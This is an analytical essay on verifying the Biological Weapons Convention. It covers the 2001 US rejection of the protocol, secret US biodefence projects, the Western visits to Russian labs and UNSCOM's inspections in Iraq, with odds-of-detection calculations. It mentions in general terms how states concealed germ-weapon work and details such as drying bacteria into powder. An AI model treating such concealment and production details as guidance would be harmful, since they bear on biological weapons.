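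Those dozen trials were easy tests, however. The governments that ran them mostly wanted visits in the protocol, and the hosts had agreed to take part. Nobody was hiding a weapons programme, so Australia's conclusion that inspections would "significantly deter violations" went well beyond what its inspectors had seen. As far as anyone knows, nobody on the teams was trying to steal anything either. The trials are good evidence that visitors can learn something useful without picking up secrets by accident, but much weaker evidence about what a visitor who came to spy could take. In a harder test, the organisers would have secretly told one team member to bring out as much confidential information as possible, then asked the company to estimate what it was worth.

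### Would a covered machine look guilty?

Mahley's fear that covering equipment would make innocent firms look suspicious applies especially to biology. So many ordinary-looking things in a biological plant can be secret that a company would have to use the protections extensively, and it might then have to choose between protecting its secrets and protecting its reputation.

Inspectors can conclude very little from a cover if nearly every innocent company uses one. All seven chemical companies in Brock's study took steps to protect their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. Inspectors would have better reason for suspicion if a company hid a fermenter and also refused to show its batch records, answer questions or offer any other explanation. A newspaper might be less careful, and Mahley was right that American companies attract more attention than most. But if covering things up makes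 a plant look guilty, a government hiding a weapons programme would also draw suspicion by doing it, and the visits would be more useful than he claimed.

The risk also depends on the number of visits. Tucker calls the American claim of unacceptable risk "a clear overstatement", since the United States would have received at most seven visits a year and could have controlled what the visitors saw. Some of those visits would have been to government laboratories. If the United States had declared 100 sites open to these visits, each would have had a 7 per cent chance of receiving one in a given year. Clarification visits and investigations would have been additional, so the total could have exceeded Tucker's limit of seven.

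Even if visits are rare, a company could lose a lot in one of them. Christopher Shays, the congressman who chaired the September 2000 hearing, said a single organism might contain the blueprint for a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But visitors under the composite text had no right to take samples, so one of them would have had to steal the organism while an escort watched. A rival willing to pay for that could more easily bribe someone who works at the plant every day.

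### Whether industry made the decision

Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, and the public evidence mostly supports him. But industry did influence the draft. Rosenberg writes that the ban on sampling during visits and the host's control of access both matched the wishes of American biotechnology companies. Both features helped make the visits weak, so the companies' demands contributed to a weakness that Mahley later gave as another reason for rejecting the protocol.

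There is less evidence that industry was behind the rejection itself. The association declined to testify at the September 2000 hearing, which led Shays to complain about its "timidity", and Rosenberg describes the industry groups as lying low in the summer of 2001. They may have lobbied in private, but American officials had been willing to go against them before. The letter that Seachrist reports was a protest against an American discussion paper on clarification visits, which the government had circulated despite the companies' opposition.

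Rosenberg goes further, saying that officials encouraged industry's complaints and used them as "a shield" for concerns of their own that they did not want to state. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol and offers no documents as evidence. Dando found some support for the claim in interviews, from which he concluded that factors other than the loss of secrets had strongly influenced American industry leaders. Industry scientists knew little about the negotiations but supported stronger measures when he asked them.

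According to Rosenberg, drug and biotechnology companies in Europe helped their governments develop policies supporting the protocol, and many of them belonged to the same multinational groups as the American companies. They had similar strains and processes to protect, but they were dealing with different governments.

Mahley's assurance to Congress in 2000 does not quite contradict his speech in 2001, because in 2000 he was describing the American negotiating position, not a finished text. But the composite text contained the protections that mattered most to companies, and he did not explain which missing protection had made a manageable risk unacceptable. Trade secrets were probably a supporting reason for a decision the administration had made on other grounds.

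In 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan the missing trial inspections in detail. An earlier group of industry experts had challenged the prevailing view that no one could monitor the convention effectively without compromising trade or defence secrets, and the new group wanted to find out whether the earlier group was right (CSIS 2004).

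## Whether defensive research can be opened to inspection

Mahley devoted a separate part of his July 2001 speech to biodefence, where revealing a gap in a country's defences may lead to deaths, not just the financial loss a company suffers when it loses a trade secret. The difficulty he described is real. If a government published the names of ten diseases against which it had vaccinated its soldiers, an enemy planning an attack would begin with the diseases missing from the list. But if the government publishes nothing, its neighbours can't tell whether its programme is defensive, and a government that wants weapons can do much of the early work in the name of defence.

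Defensive and offensive work overlap because scientists have to test defences against the germs an attacker might use. They need the live germ to find out whether a vaccine works, and they need to know how it behaves in the air to test a mask or a detector. To plan for an attack, they must work out how an attacker would carry it out. At each step they learn things that an attacker would also like to know. The clearest differences come later, when an army makes the germ in large quantities, fills weapons with it and trains troops to use them. A state can put off all of these steps until it expects a war.

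The hardest defensive research to open to inspection is threat assessment, the study of attacks that nobody has yet made, because it may produce a secret report on how to defeat a vaccine rather than a better vaccine.

### What the draft asked of defence programmes

An early draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group would have made each state declare "[all]" facilities in its defence programme, the brackets showing that delegates had not agreed on the word. The composite text would have required less. As Pearson and colleagues describe it, a government would have summarised the research it had carried out and the aims and main elements of its whole programme, including any testing and production. A programme consisting of one person following the scientific literature would not have counted. The government would also have filled in a form for each of its larger defence laboratories. On that form, it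 would have given the total quantity of biological material at the site in the past year, but only as a range.

The exemptions were generous. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, point out that a country with fewer than ten laboratories meeting the criteria had to declare only the largest 80 per cent of them, and could choose how to measure their size. A country with five such laboratories would have declared four. If it wanted to leave out one with a large budget but little floor space, it could have ranked them by floor space. An exempt laboratory would have received no random visits and perhaps no clarification visits. Other governments could have gained access to it only through an investigation.

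According to Steinbruner and colleagues, the United States insisted on most of these limits, citing its drug industry's secrets and the threat assessments it was conducting out of fear of bioterrorism. It had also proposed its own wording, and Pearson and colleagues list American working papers on defence declarations from October 1998 and June 1999.

In a statement published by International Information Programs, Mahley admitted that the composite text met several American demands on biodefence, but he still found parts of it "inimical to legitimate national security efforts". He said the exemptions would let a weapons-maker conceal significant work at sites it could lawfully leave undeclared. But if negotiators closed the gaps by making governments declare everything, he said, the risk to American secrets would become "truly unbearable". The United States had the most to lose because its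 defence programme was the largest that anyone had described in the talks. He thought the countries with which it shared its results should worry too.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the declarations did not require a government to reveal any vulnerability or national security information. They added that other countries with active defence programmes had studied the same text without finding it harmful, and that the United States already published more about its biodefence than any other country. They also quoted a clause in the draft that protected every member's right to carry out defensive research. That clause doesn't answer Mahley, who feared that other governments would learn from the research, not that they would forbid it. The rest of the reply is stronger, because he never said which provisions would cause the harm.

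He could have made a better case. A country can give away secrets even on a form that doesn't require any, because a summary of its research shows what its government is worried about. A foreign intelligence service that read ten years of such summaries, with the names of the laboratories and the quantities they held, could see which threats had suddenly received funding and which had received none.

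Steinbruner and colleagues thought this fear missed the larger point. In their view, no country could defend itself against a skilful germ attack, which would be secret and would overwhelm its hospitals, so it had to prevent one. Prevention required knowing what other countries were doing, and a country would have to reveal its own work in exchange. They probably underrated defence, since early detection and a stock of the right drug can save many people even when they cannot save everyone. They also noted that the United States was not collecting the information it would have needed to fill in even the shortened forms, so American officials were refusing to show other governments a list they had not compiled.

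### Visits to Russian laboratories

Three governments had already tried to open their germ laboratories to one another. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat was a nominally civilian organisation that did research and production for the programme. After Margaret Thatcher and the elder George Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had said, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat's institutes. The main public account of what followed is a chapter in the *Verification Yearbook 2002* by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist and the only person to take part in every visit on all sides.

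The visitors saw four institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team and even its vaccinations, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers. At an institute in Siberia, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were agricultural equipment and some other machines were salt grinders, but the visitors knew what Pasechnik had said the equipment was for.

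A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas it saw derelict production equipment and lines for filling weapons, and at Fort Detrick in Maryland partly dismantled test chambers, all left over from the programme that Nixon had ended in 1969. At Dugway in Utah it found working outdoor test grids, which the Americans had used for defensive work during the Gulf War. The team concluded that the United States had mothballed its weapons programme and could restart it. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match Western concerns about the Soviet programme, and he is surely right about the motive. But someone who knew nothing about the two countries beyond what this equipment showed could have found the charge plausible.

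The three governments formalised the process in a joint statement issued in Moscow in September 1992. Russia, which had by then replaced the Soviet Union, said that it had ended offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test site. It agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site at any time, with protection for trade secrets. The statement also provided for work on military sites, past programmes, joint defence research and the conversion of old weapons plants. Kelly counts six planned working groups. In 1999 a British minister told Parliament that one working group had met, twice, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of its debates.

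The results of the new agreement were mixed from the start. President Yeltsin ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, and a panel of senior Russian academics conducted it in November 1992 with American and British observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the academics listened. The panel concluded that nothing improper was going on, and the observers left frustrated.

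In the autumn of 1993 and in January 1994, Western teams visited Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. (A minister's reply in Hansard (1994) puts the number of non-military sites at five, which agrees with Kelly if the minister was including the institute where the inquiry took place.) The two sides now quarrelled about what counted as a "site". The institutes at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, but the Russians held that the visits could not go beyond the legal boundary of the named institute. They offered to open the neighbouring buildings if the visitors gave up other sites.

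The visitors still found that Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk had large production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers, space for filling weapons and far more containment than their current work required. Kelly writes that all three showed evidence of activity after 1975, when the convention came into force. The visits supported what Pasechnik had told the British about the sites they reached, but produced no "smoking gun". The team could learn this much from ambiguous equipment because it could compare what it saw with Pasechnik's description and, later, with that of Kantajan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. Alibekov had been on the Soviet side in the 1991 visits and confirmed after defecting that the hosts had deceived the visitors.

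In early 1994 the Russians made return visits to two Pfizer sites, to a government animal-disease centre in New York State, and to Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool. They said they suspected Evans of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, Evans let the Russians see what they asked for and satisfied Kelly, at least, that it had nothing to hide. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business, but he counts the company's anger among the causes of the American decision in 2001.

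### Why the military sites stayed closed

The armed forces had run the core of the Soviet programme, with Biopreparat only at its edge, so the three governments tried to agree on "Rules of the Road" for visits to military laboratories. When they met in London in April 1994, the Russians wanted to limit each visit to two days and to only part of a location, and they wanted both sides to agree on its aims in advance. The Americans and British described their former weapons programmes in confidence. The Russians described theirs only at a second meeting, in Moscow that autumn, and their account fell well short of what the others expected.

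Russia also raised the issue of laboratories that the three countries ran abroad, which the parties never resolved. They met for the last time in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state about the process and received no answer. By then, Western governments had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. The process ended without any Western team entering a Russian military laboratory.

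The refusal does not prove that a weapons programme continued, though Kelly came close to treating it as proof. A general with real defensive secrets would also have wanted short visits and narrow limits, and the United States asked for similar protections for its own laboratories in the Ad Hoc Group at about the same time. The evidence against Russia was mainly its past conduct. It had inherited a secret programme, lied about it to visitors and then given a poor account of it. Kelly concludes that managed access fails unless the hosts cooperate a great deal, and that hosts who abuse it create new suspicions.

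The agreement also did little to reassure anyone else. Its terms allowed the three governments to exchange information only in confidence, as a British defence minister explained when a member of Parliament asked what Russia had revealed (Hansard, April 1994). Confidentiality made it easier for each country to talk about its past, but the convention's other members had to rely on the three governments' word.

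### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* on three secret US biodefense projects. All three had begun under President Clinton.

In the first, code-named Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had a contractor build and test copies of a small Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would work. The copies had no fuse and carried no dangerous germ. In another, Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same and whether intelligence agencies would notice. The staff made only harmless bacteria. In the last, Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described publicly,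 and to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

Officials defended all three as lawful. They argued that the convention allows work on germs for "protective" purposes and that the government could not protect people from weapons it did not understand. On the day the article appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke confirmed the anthrax plan and said it complied with the treaty.

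For the anthrax strain this is a good argument, provided that the quantities were small. The vaccine was meant for American soldiers, and the way to find out whether it worked was to test it against the strain. The Nevada factory made nothing that the treaty forbids. The bomb is harder to defend, and some Clinton administration officials had doubted that it was legal. Article I allows germs to be held for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception. The government's lawyers could answer that the ban covers only equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and that a copy without a fuse, built for study, was designed for something else. Both readings fit the text, but the second would let any country build germ bombs as long as it said it was studying them, and the United States is unlikely to have accepted that from Iran.

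Critics emphasized that double standard and pointed out that the United States had left these projects out of its yearly reports to the convention's other members. The United Nations form for those reports asks for "detailed information" on defence research, including work by contractors. The omission broke a political promise but did not violate the treaty.

The report also changed how people read the July refusal. Administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The draft would probably have required the United States to declare the contractor's laboratory in Ohio that was to make the altered anthrax. The national security concern that Mahley cited was therefore a real reason for the refusal, and it may have mattered more than the trade secrets he discussed at greater length. But it doesn't follow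 that the Americans were hiding a weapons programme. None of the three projects produced a usable weapon, and no one has shown that the government meant to make one.

Former senior officials also said in the article that the agencies had coordinated so badly that the Clinton White House did not know the full extent of the work. A duty to declare defence research would have forced someone in Washington to make a complete list of the projects and ask a lawyer about each one.

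### The years after the anthrax letters

Two weeks after the article, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded by funding biodefence heavily. By about the end of 2009 the United States had spent $49 billion on it since 2001, according to Amy Smithson, a biological weapons specialist quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Much of this went on hospitals, drugs and basic research rather than secret threat studies. But the money also paid for new high-containment laboratories and gave many more people access to dangerous microbes.

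The FBI eventually concluded that the letters, the worst germ attack in American history, came from inside the defence programme. It identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's institute at Fort Detrick, one of the sites the Soviet team had toured in 1991. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

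The government also built a centre at Fort Detrick whose work included threat assessment. Tucker warned in 2004 that such work could start a cycle in which each country studied new weapons because it suspected others of doing so. Barack Obama's administration offered somewhat more openness, saying it would publish its yearly returns on the internet and invite one foreign visitor to Fort Detrick. Smithson thought other countries would want more openness from a government that had spent so much.

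### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia used the problem of defensive research against the United States, alleging that Ukrainian laboratories were developing biological weapons with American money. The Pentagon had been paying for laboratory work in Ukraine since 2005, through a programme that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons sites. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, clinics and other health sites, to make them safer and better at detecting outbreaks. The UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

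Russia used both of the convention's procedures. It first called a formal consultation under Article V, and the members met in Geneva in late August and early September 2022. The United States and Ukraine answered the allegations at length, Russia said its questions remained unresolved, and the meeting ended without an agreed finding. In October Russia became the first country to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

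The documents Russia produced described disease surveillance and laboratory repairs, and they didn't support the charge. But the procedure couldn't clear Ukraine either, because nobody had inspected anything. Under the composite text, a majority of the Executive Council could have sent a professional team to investigate and write a report. Russia might have rejected the report, but governments that couldn't judge the dispute themselves would have had a source besides the two sides' statements.

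Since 2021 the US State Department has stated in its yearly compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and it has raised concerns about China and Iran. The public versions give very little evidence. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite pictures of large new laboratory buildings at Sergiev Posad, a Russian military site near Moscow that had been part of the Soviet programme. Russia says its military laboratories do defensive work. Satellite pictures can show that a building has the ventilation a high-containment laboratory needs, but they can't show whether the staff intend their work for defence.

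### What a government can show

Some governments have started inviting other countries to review their work without waiting for a treaty. France proposed these peer reviews in 2011 and tried one in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed in 2015, and in 2016 Germany opened its army's microbiology institute in Munich to foreign experts. The host decides what to show, and visitors can't demand to see more.

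In November 2018, Georgia invited about twenty foreign experts to inspect an American-funded laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of secret weapons work. The experts reported that the laboratory had been open with them and that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Russia declined its invitation and kept making the accusation. The visit was still useful to countries that had not made up their minds, but a visit cannot persuade an accuser who refuses to attend, and an accuser who doesn't believe the charge has good reason to refuse.

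These visits, and the 1994 visit to the company in Liverpool, suggest that a government can safely name its defence laboratories, publish their budgets and general aims, give quantities in broad ranges, and let foreigners walk through and talk to the staff. A competent intelligence service can see most of this anyway. But a government cannot safely reveal which attacks would succeed: which germs its vaccines fail to stop, what its detectors miss, and how it would respond in the first hours.

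Threat assessments fall between the two, and they are the projects most likely to alarm other countries. A government could perhaps announce that such a project exists, say why it considers the work lawful and keep the results secret. Even a limited announcement like that can reveal a weakness. If the United States had declared the Nevada factory in 1999, it would have revealed that it was not sure it could detect one like it. But a terrorist could have guessed that anyway, and other governments would have heard about the factory from Washington instead of from a newspaper.

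## Whether inspections would catch a violator

The risk a government should accept to its trade secrets and defence plans depends partly on how likely inspectors are to catch a violator. Mahley and the protocol's supporters could both back their answers with figures because they were calculating different probabilities.

### Two ways to work out the odds

As an illustration, suppose a country has N sites that could do weapons work, and its weapons programme is equally likely to be at any of them. Visitors make v random visits a year to the sites the country has declared, and a visit to the weapons site has a chance p of revealing the violation. The yearly chance of catching the violation is then about (v/N) × p. The number of declared sites doesn't affect the result. A longer list is more likely to include the weapons site, but each site on it is less likely to be visited, and the two effects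 cancel.

With 10,000 sites, seven visits a year (the most the composite text allowed in one country) and a p of one half, the chance of finding the programme is 0.035 per cent a year. At that rate, visitors would need almost 2,900 years on average to find it, which illustrates Mahley's sampling argument.

Now suppose that the country declares 50 sites and the programme is at one of them. Seven visits a year would give that site a 14 per cent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 53 per cent chance over five years. Supporters of the protocol had a case like this in mind, since the declared sites were meant to be those most useful to a weapons-maker.

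| Where the programme is | Chance of a visit in a year | Chance of discovery in a year | Chance of discovery over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be at any of 10,000 sites | 0.07% | 0.035% | 0.17% |
| At one of 50 declared sites | 14% | 7% | 30% |
| At a site the government chose not to declare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mahley calculated the odds of finding a programme that could be anywhere, while the supporters calculated the risk a violator runs by using a declared site. Both calculations are correct, but neither accounts for a government choosing where to put its programme, knowing which sites it has declared. Random visits will never reach an undeclared site, so only an investigation, a query about a missing declaration or foreign intelligence could expose a programme there. The 14 per cent figure is therefore useful mainly if moving to an undeclared site has drawbacks for the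 violator, as MacEachin argued it would.

It is also a best case. With 2,500 declared sites worldwide, a site would have an average 3.6 per cent chance of a visit each year, or about 17 per cent over five years.

### Why most alarms would be false

Inspectors can also suspect innocent sites, and when violators are rare, most suspicions will be wrong. Suppose, in another invented example, that one declared site in 500 is doing weapons work, and that inspectors see something suspicious at half of the guilty sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. In 1,000 visits, they would go to two guilty sites and 998 innocent ones and raise about 51 alarms, only one of them correct. At 75 visits a year, the organisation would have nearly four false alarms annually and would detect a real violation about once in 13 years.

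Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would still leave ten alarms out of eleven wrong. A follow-up visit would help too. If it had the original error rates (missing half of guilty sites and flagging 5 per cent of innocent ones) and its mistakes were independent of the first visit's, about one in six of the sites that failed both visits would be guilty. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a harmless factory with unusually good air filters would look odd to the second team as well.

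These odds help justify the draft's slow sequence of letters, meetings and clarification visits, which would have given an innocent company several chances to explain itself before anyone accused it. They also partly support Mahley's fear for the reputations of innocent firms, since a newspaper that learned of an alarm might report it without considering the odds.

### The inspectors' powers in Iraq

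The fullest test of biological inspections against a government with something to hide took place in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, later published a frank account of the inspectors' mistakes in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

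UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared the site. They could interview people, copy records, take photographs from the air and send samples abroad for analysis. Their Iraqi escorts usually learned which site was being inspected only when the inspectors got there. Visitors under the composite text would have given two weeks' notice, taken no samples and seen only what their hosts chose to show them.

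### What the first visits missed

In April 1991, three months after filling bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins, Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. In May it gave the UN a list of supposedly ordinary biological facilities, which included the four sites it later admitted using for weapons. The first biological inspectors did not arrive until August. By then, UNMOVIC reports, Iraq had removed documents, decontaminated and renovated buildings, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories. It now admitted only to some military research at one site, Salman Pak.

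The main production site was Al Hakam, which Iraq built in the desert south-west of Baghdad in 1988 without foreign contractors. Iraq told the inspectors that the plant was for making animal feed. It later said that the plant had produced 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

The team that went there in September 1991 was suspicious because of the air defences, the bunker-like buildings set far apart and the weak business case for the plant. But a laboratory reported no warfare agents in the team's samples. The inspectors also assumed that nobody would grow dangerous germs in a plant with so little protection for the staff, but the Iraqis had accepted that risk. Inspectors returned for one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993.

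The inspectors did no better at other sites. They visited Al Dawrah, a vaccine plant in the suburbs of Baghdad, between 1991 and 1995 and judged it legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design. Iraq had made botulinum toxin there after putting up a few partitions. At a third site, Al Fudaliyah, they took no samples. In October 1991, UN chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, without understanding what the black stripes and unusual inner coating on some of them meant.

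Foreign intelligence was not much help. According to UNMOVIC, none of the sites that inspectors visited on tips from other governments had been part of the programme, and none of the tips mentioned Al Hakam, Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah. Smithson (2025) adds in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that during the war, American-led forces had bombed a baby-milk factory unconnected to the programme and left Al Hakam untouched.

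This suggests that a p of one half is too high, at least if "revealing" a violation means proving it. Inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol offered visited Al Hakam in three successive years without finding proof. If p were one tenth, a programme at one of 50 declared sites would face a 1.4 per cent chance of discovery each year and about 7 per cent over five years. But a visit is much more likely to raise a good question than to prove a violation, as the first team's doubts about Al Hakam show, and the protocol's supporters had mostly promised only that visits would raise such questions.

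### Seventeen missing tonnes

An audit of growth medium exposed the programme. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture a plant needs to grow bacteria in quantity, and it can be bought as a powder. In the autumn of 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to match the equipment and medium that Iraq had acquired against known uses.

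The United Nations (1995) reported in April that Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of growth medium a year, but that a single Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988, supposedly for them. That amount would have lasted the hospitals about two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But the medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once someone opens it. The order had also left out the kinds that hospitals use most. Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. It had supposedly sent none to the regions where there were no riots. Officials produced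 delivery documents, then admitted that they had "recreated" them. (The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives totals of 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing.)

Inspectors got more evidence from foreign suppliers. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq flatly denied. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had falsified a certificate for a fermenter bound for Al Hakam by naming a different site as its destination.

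Inspectors can't account for living organisms the way they account for nuclear material, but a government needs growth medium to produce them, and UNSCOM could count how much Iraq had imported. A more careful violator could get around this check too. Smithson reports that after having trouble importing medium in 1990, Iraq learned to make its own from local products such as whey and cornstarch.

### The admission and the defector

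On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and had produced warfare agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's secret weapons programmes, left for Jordan, where he received asylum. Ten days later Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding information, withdrew the declaration they had submitted on 4 August, and admitted that Iraq had used more sites and had filled 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs. UNMOVIC later put the number of bombs at 157. On 20 August the inspectors obtained a large cache of documents.

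The inspectors therefore obtained the first admission five weeks before Kamel defected. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes this admission to their investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Although UNSCOM was assessing its own work, the dates support its account. But Iraq admitted filling weapons, and using Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah, only after Kamel had left.

Iraq also had a strong reason to talk, because it wanted the Security Council to lift the sanctions that blocked its oil exports. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, reports that at least two Council members began pressing for an end to trade sanctions in March 1995, just as the evidence about growth medium emerged and convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme. In June the United Nations (1995) reported that Iraq was offering to resolve the biological questions only after UNSCOM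 agreed that all other subjects were closed.

A defector can also be wrong. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Smithson notes that their claim about germ factories on trucks and trains rested on a single defector, code-named Curveball. UN inspectors returned that November and found no evidence of a revived programme before they withdrew in March 2003. After the American-led invasion, a search team confirmed that there was no active programme. Governments had several reasons for going to war, but Colin Powell emphasised the mobile factories when he argued for war at the United Nations.

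### What a treaty could copy

Iraq accepted these inspections because it had lost a war, and few governments would agree to anything like them voluntarily. The October 1995 report by the United Nations lists 79 sites under biological monitoring, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Inspectors had made more than 150 visits in about six months, over 20 of them to Al Hakam, while the composite text would have allowed at most 120 visits a year worldwide. UNSCOM could also keep asking questions for four years, while a facility investigation under the draft could last no more than 84 hours. Iraq also stood to have an oil embargo lifted in return for honest answers, an incentive that an ordinary treaty does not have.

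Al Hakam also might not have appeared in a treaty declaration. Iraq listed it in May 1991, when foreign inspectors were about to get access to the whole country. Under the protocol, Iraq could have tried leaving it out, and then inspectors making random visits would not have gone there.

A treaty organisation could still copy some of UNSCOM's methods. Exporting countries could compare their sales records with a buyer's declarations without entering a building. Inspection teams could include people who know the industry a plant claims to be in. Someone from the animal-feed industry might have seen sooner that Al Hakam made no sense as a feed plant. UNMOVIC also recommends starting inspections promptly, testing samples in more than one laboratory because tests can give false positives and false negatives, and keeping them in case better tests become available.

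The composite text gave hosts two weeks to clean up and banned sampling during visits, so it would have prevented some of this inspection work. UNMOVIC thought that a better sampling policy might have exposed the Iraqi programme earlier. When inspectors sampled Al Hakam's dump sites in 1996, after Iraq had admitted to the programme, they found elevated levels of anthrax spores.

### Whether low odds deter

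A government may decide against a weapons programme even if it doesn't expect inspectors to find it. Weapons programmes take years, so a small yearly risk of detection adds up. A programme with a 7 per cent chance of being detected each year has slightly less than an even chance of staying hidden for ten years, while at 1.4 per cent a year it has an 87 per cent chance.

How much these odds deter a violator depends on what happens after discovery. Pearson and colleagues wanted a government considering biological weapons to conclude that the weapons would have little value, that others would detect them and that it would "incur an unacceptable penalty". The composite text left binding sanctions to the Security Council, so a country that had a veto, or a friend with one, might have risked little more than disgrace.

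Visits would also have made a secret programme harder to run, even if inspectors found nothing, because managers at a declared site would have had to falsify records, rehearse cover stories and trust more people to keep quiet.

Iraq provides some evidence that inspections can deter violations. Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped run the monitoring there, argues in a paper summarised by The Trench that the monitoring deterred Iraq from restarting banned work between 1995 and 1998. No evidence of such work in those years has emerged. UNMOVIC says more cautiously that inspections combined with sanctions "may have been a deterrent". UNMOVIC's claim is easier to defend, because Iraq was also short of money and had lost its main plant in 1996.

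Inspections did less to stop Iraq from preparing to restart its weapons work. According to Smithson, Al Hakam produced about 40 tonnes of biological pesticide a year from 1992 to 1996. The product was peaceful, but by making it the weapons scientists learned how to dry bacteria into a fine powder. The plant's chief technician later claimed that staff could have switched the production line to anthrax within a week. Smithson also writes that when the Soviet leadership approved the first British and American visits, Gorbachev stipulated that weapons work should resume afterwards. A government can pause its work for an occasional visit with two weeks' notice, but pausing would be much harder if inspectors lived in the country and arrived unannounced.

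### How much a clean report should reassure

Iraq gives some support to the argument that inspections can create false confidence. CBW Events describes a report, apparently from 1994, which concluded that Al Hakam could not produce biological weapons because it lacked the proper containment. The report also concluded that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities except technical details. Iraq's admissions in 1995 showed that both conclusions were wrong.

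An inspection that finds nothing should reassure a government only a little if inspectors would probably miss a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a plant is making weapons, and that inspectors would notice one time in ten if it were. After an inspection that finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 18 per cent. If inspectors would notice half the time, it should lower its estimate to about 11 per cent. It would be a mistake to stop worrying in either case, but a worse one in the first.

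Inspectors can help prevent this mistake by saying what they could not check. In its April 1995 report, the United Nations warned that it could not be certain its monitoring covered every site that needed it. According to the Arms Control Association, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, said in 1999 that it saw no sign of meaningful amounts of weapons material left in Iraq but could not rule out prohibited materials with absolute certainty. However, a government that wants to keep suspecting a country can always quote such caveats.

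### Sequencing, open data and AI

Inspectors now have some tools that UNSCOM lacked, such as cheap genome sequencing. Sequencing could help at the cattle-vaccine plant, where finding anthrax would not prove a violation. Most anthrax vaccines for cattle use a strain that has lost the genes for the germ's protective capsule, so a genetic test could show whether a fermenter contained the vaccine strain or a dangerous one. But inspectors would need a sample, and the company might refuse to give one. UNMOVIC also warned in 2006 that disposable production equipment and self-cleaning systems would make traces of a violation harder to find.

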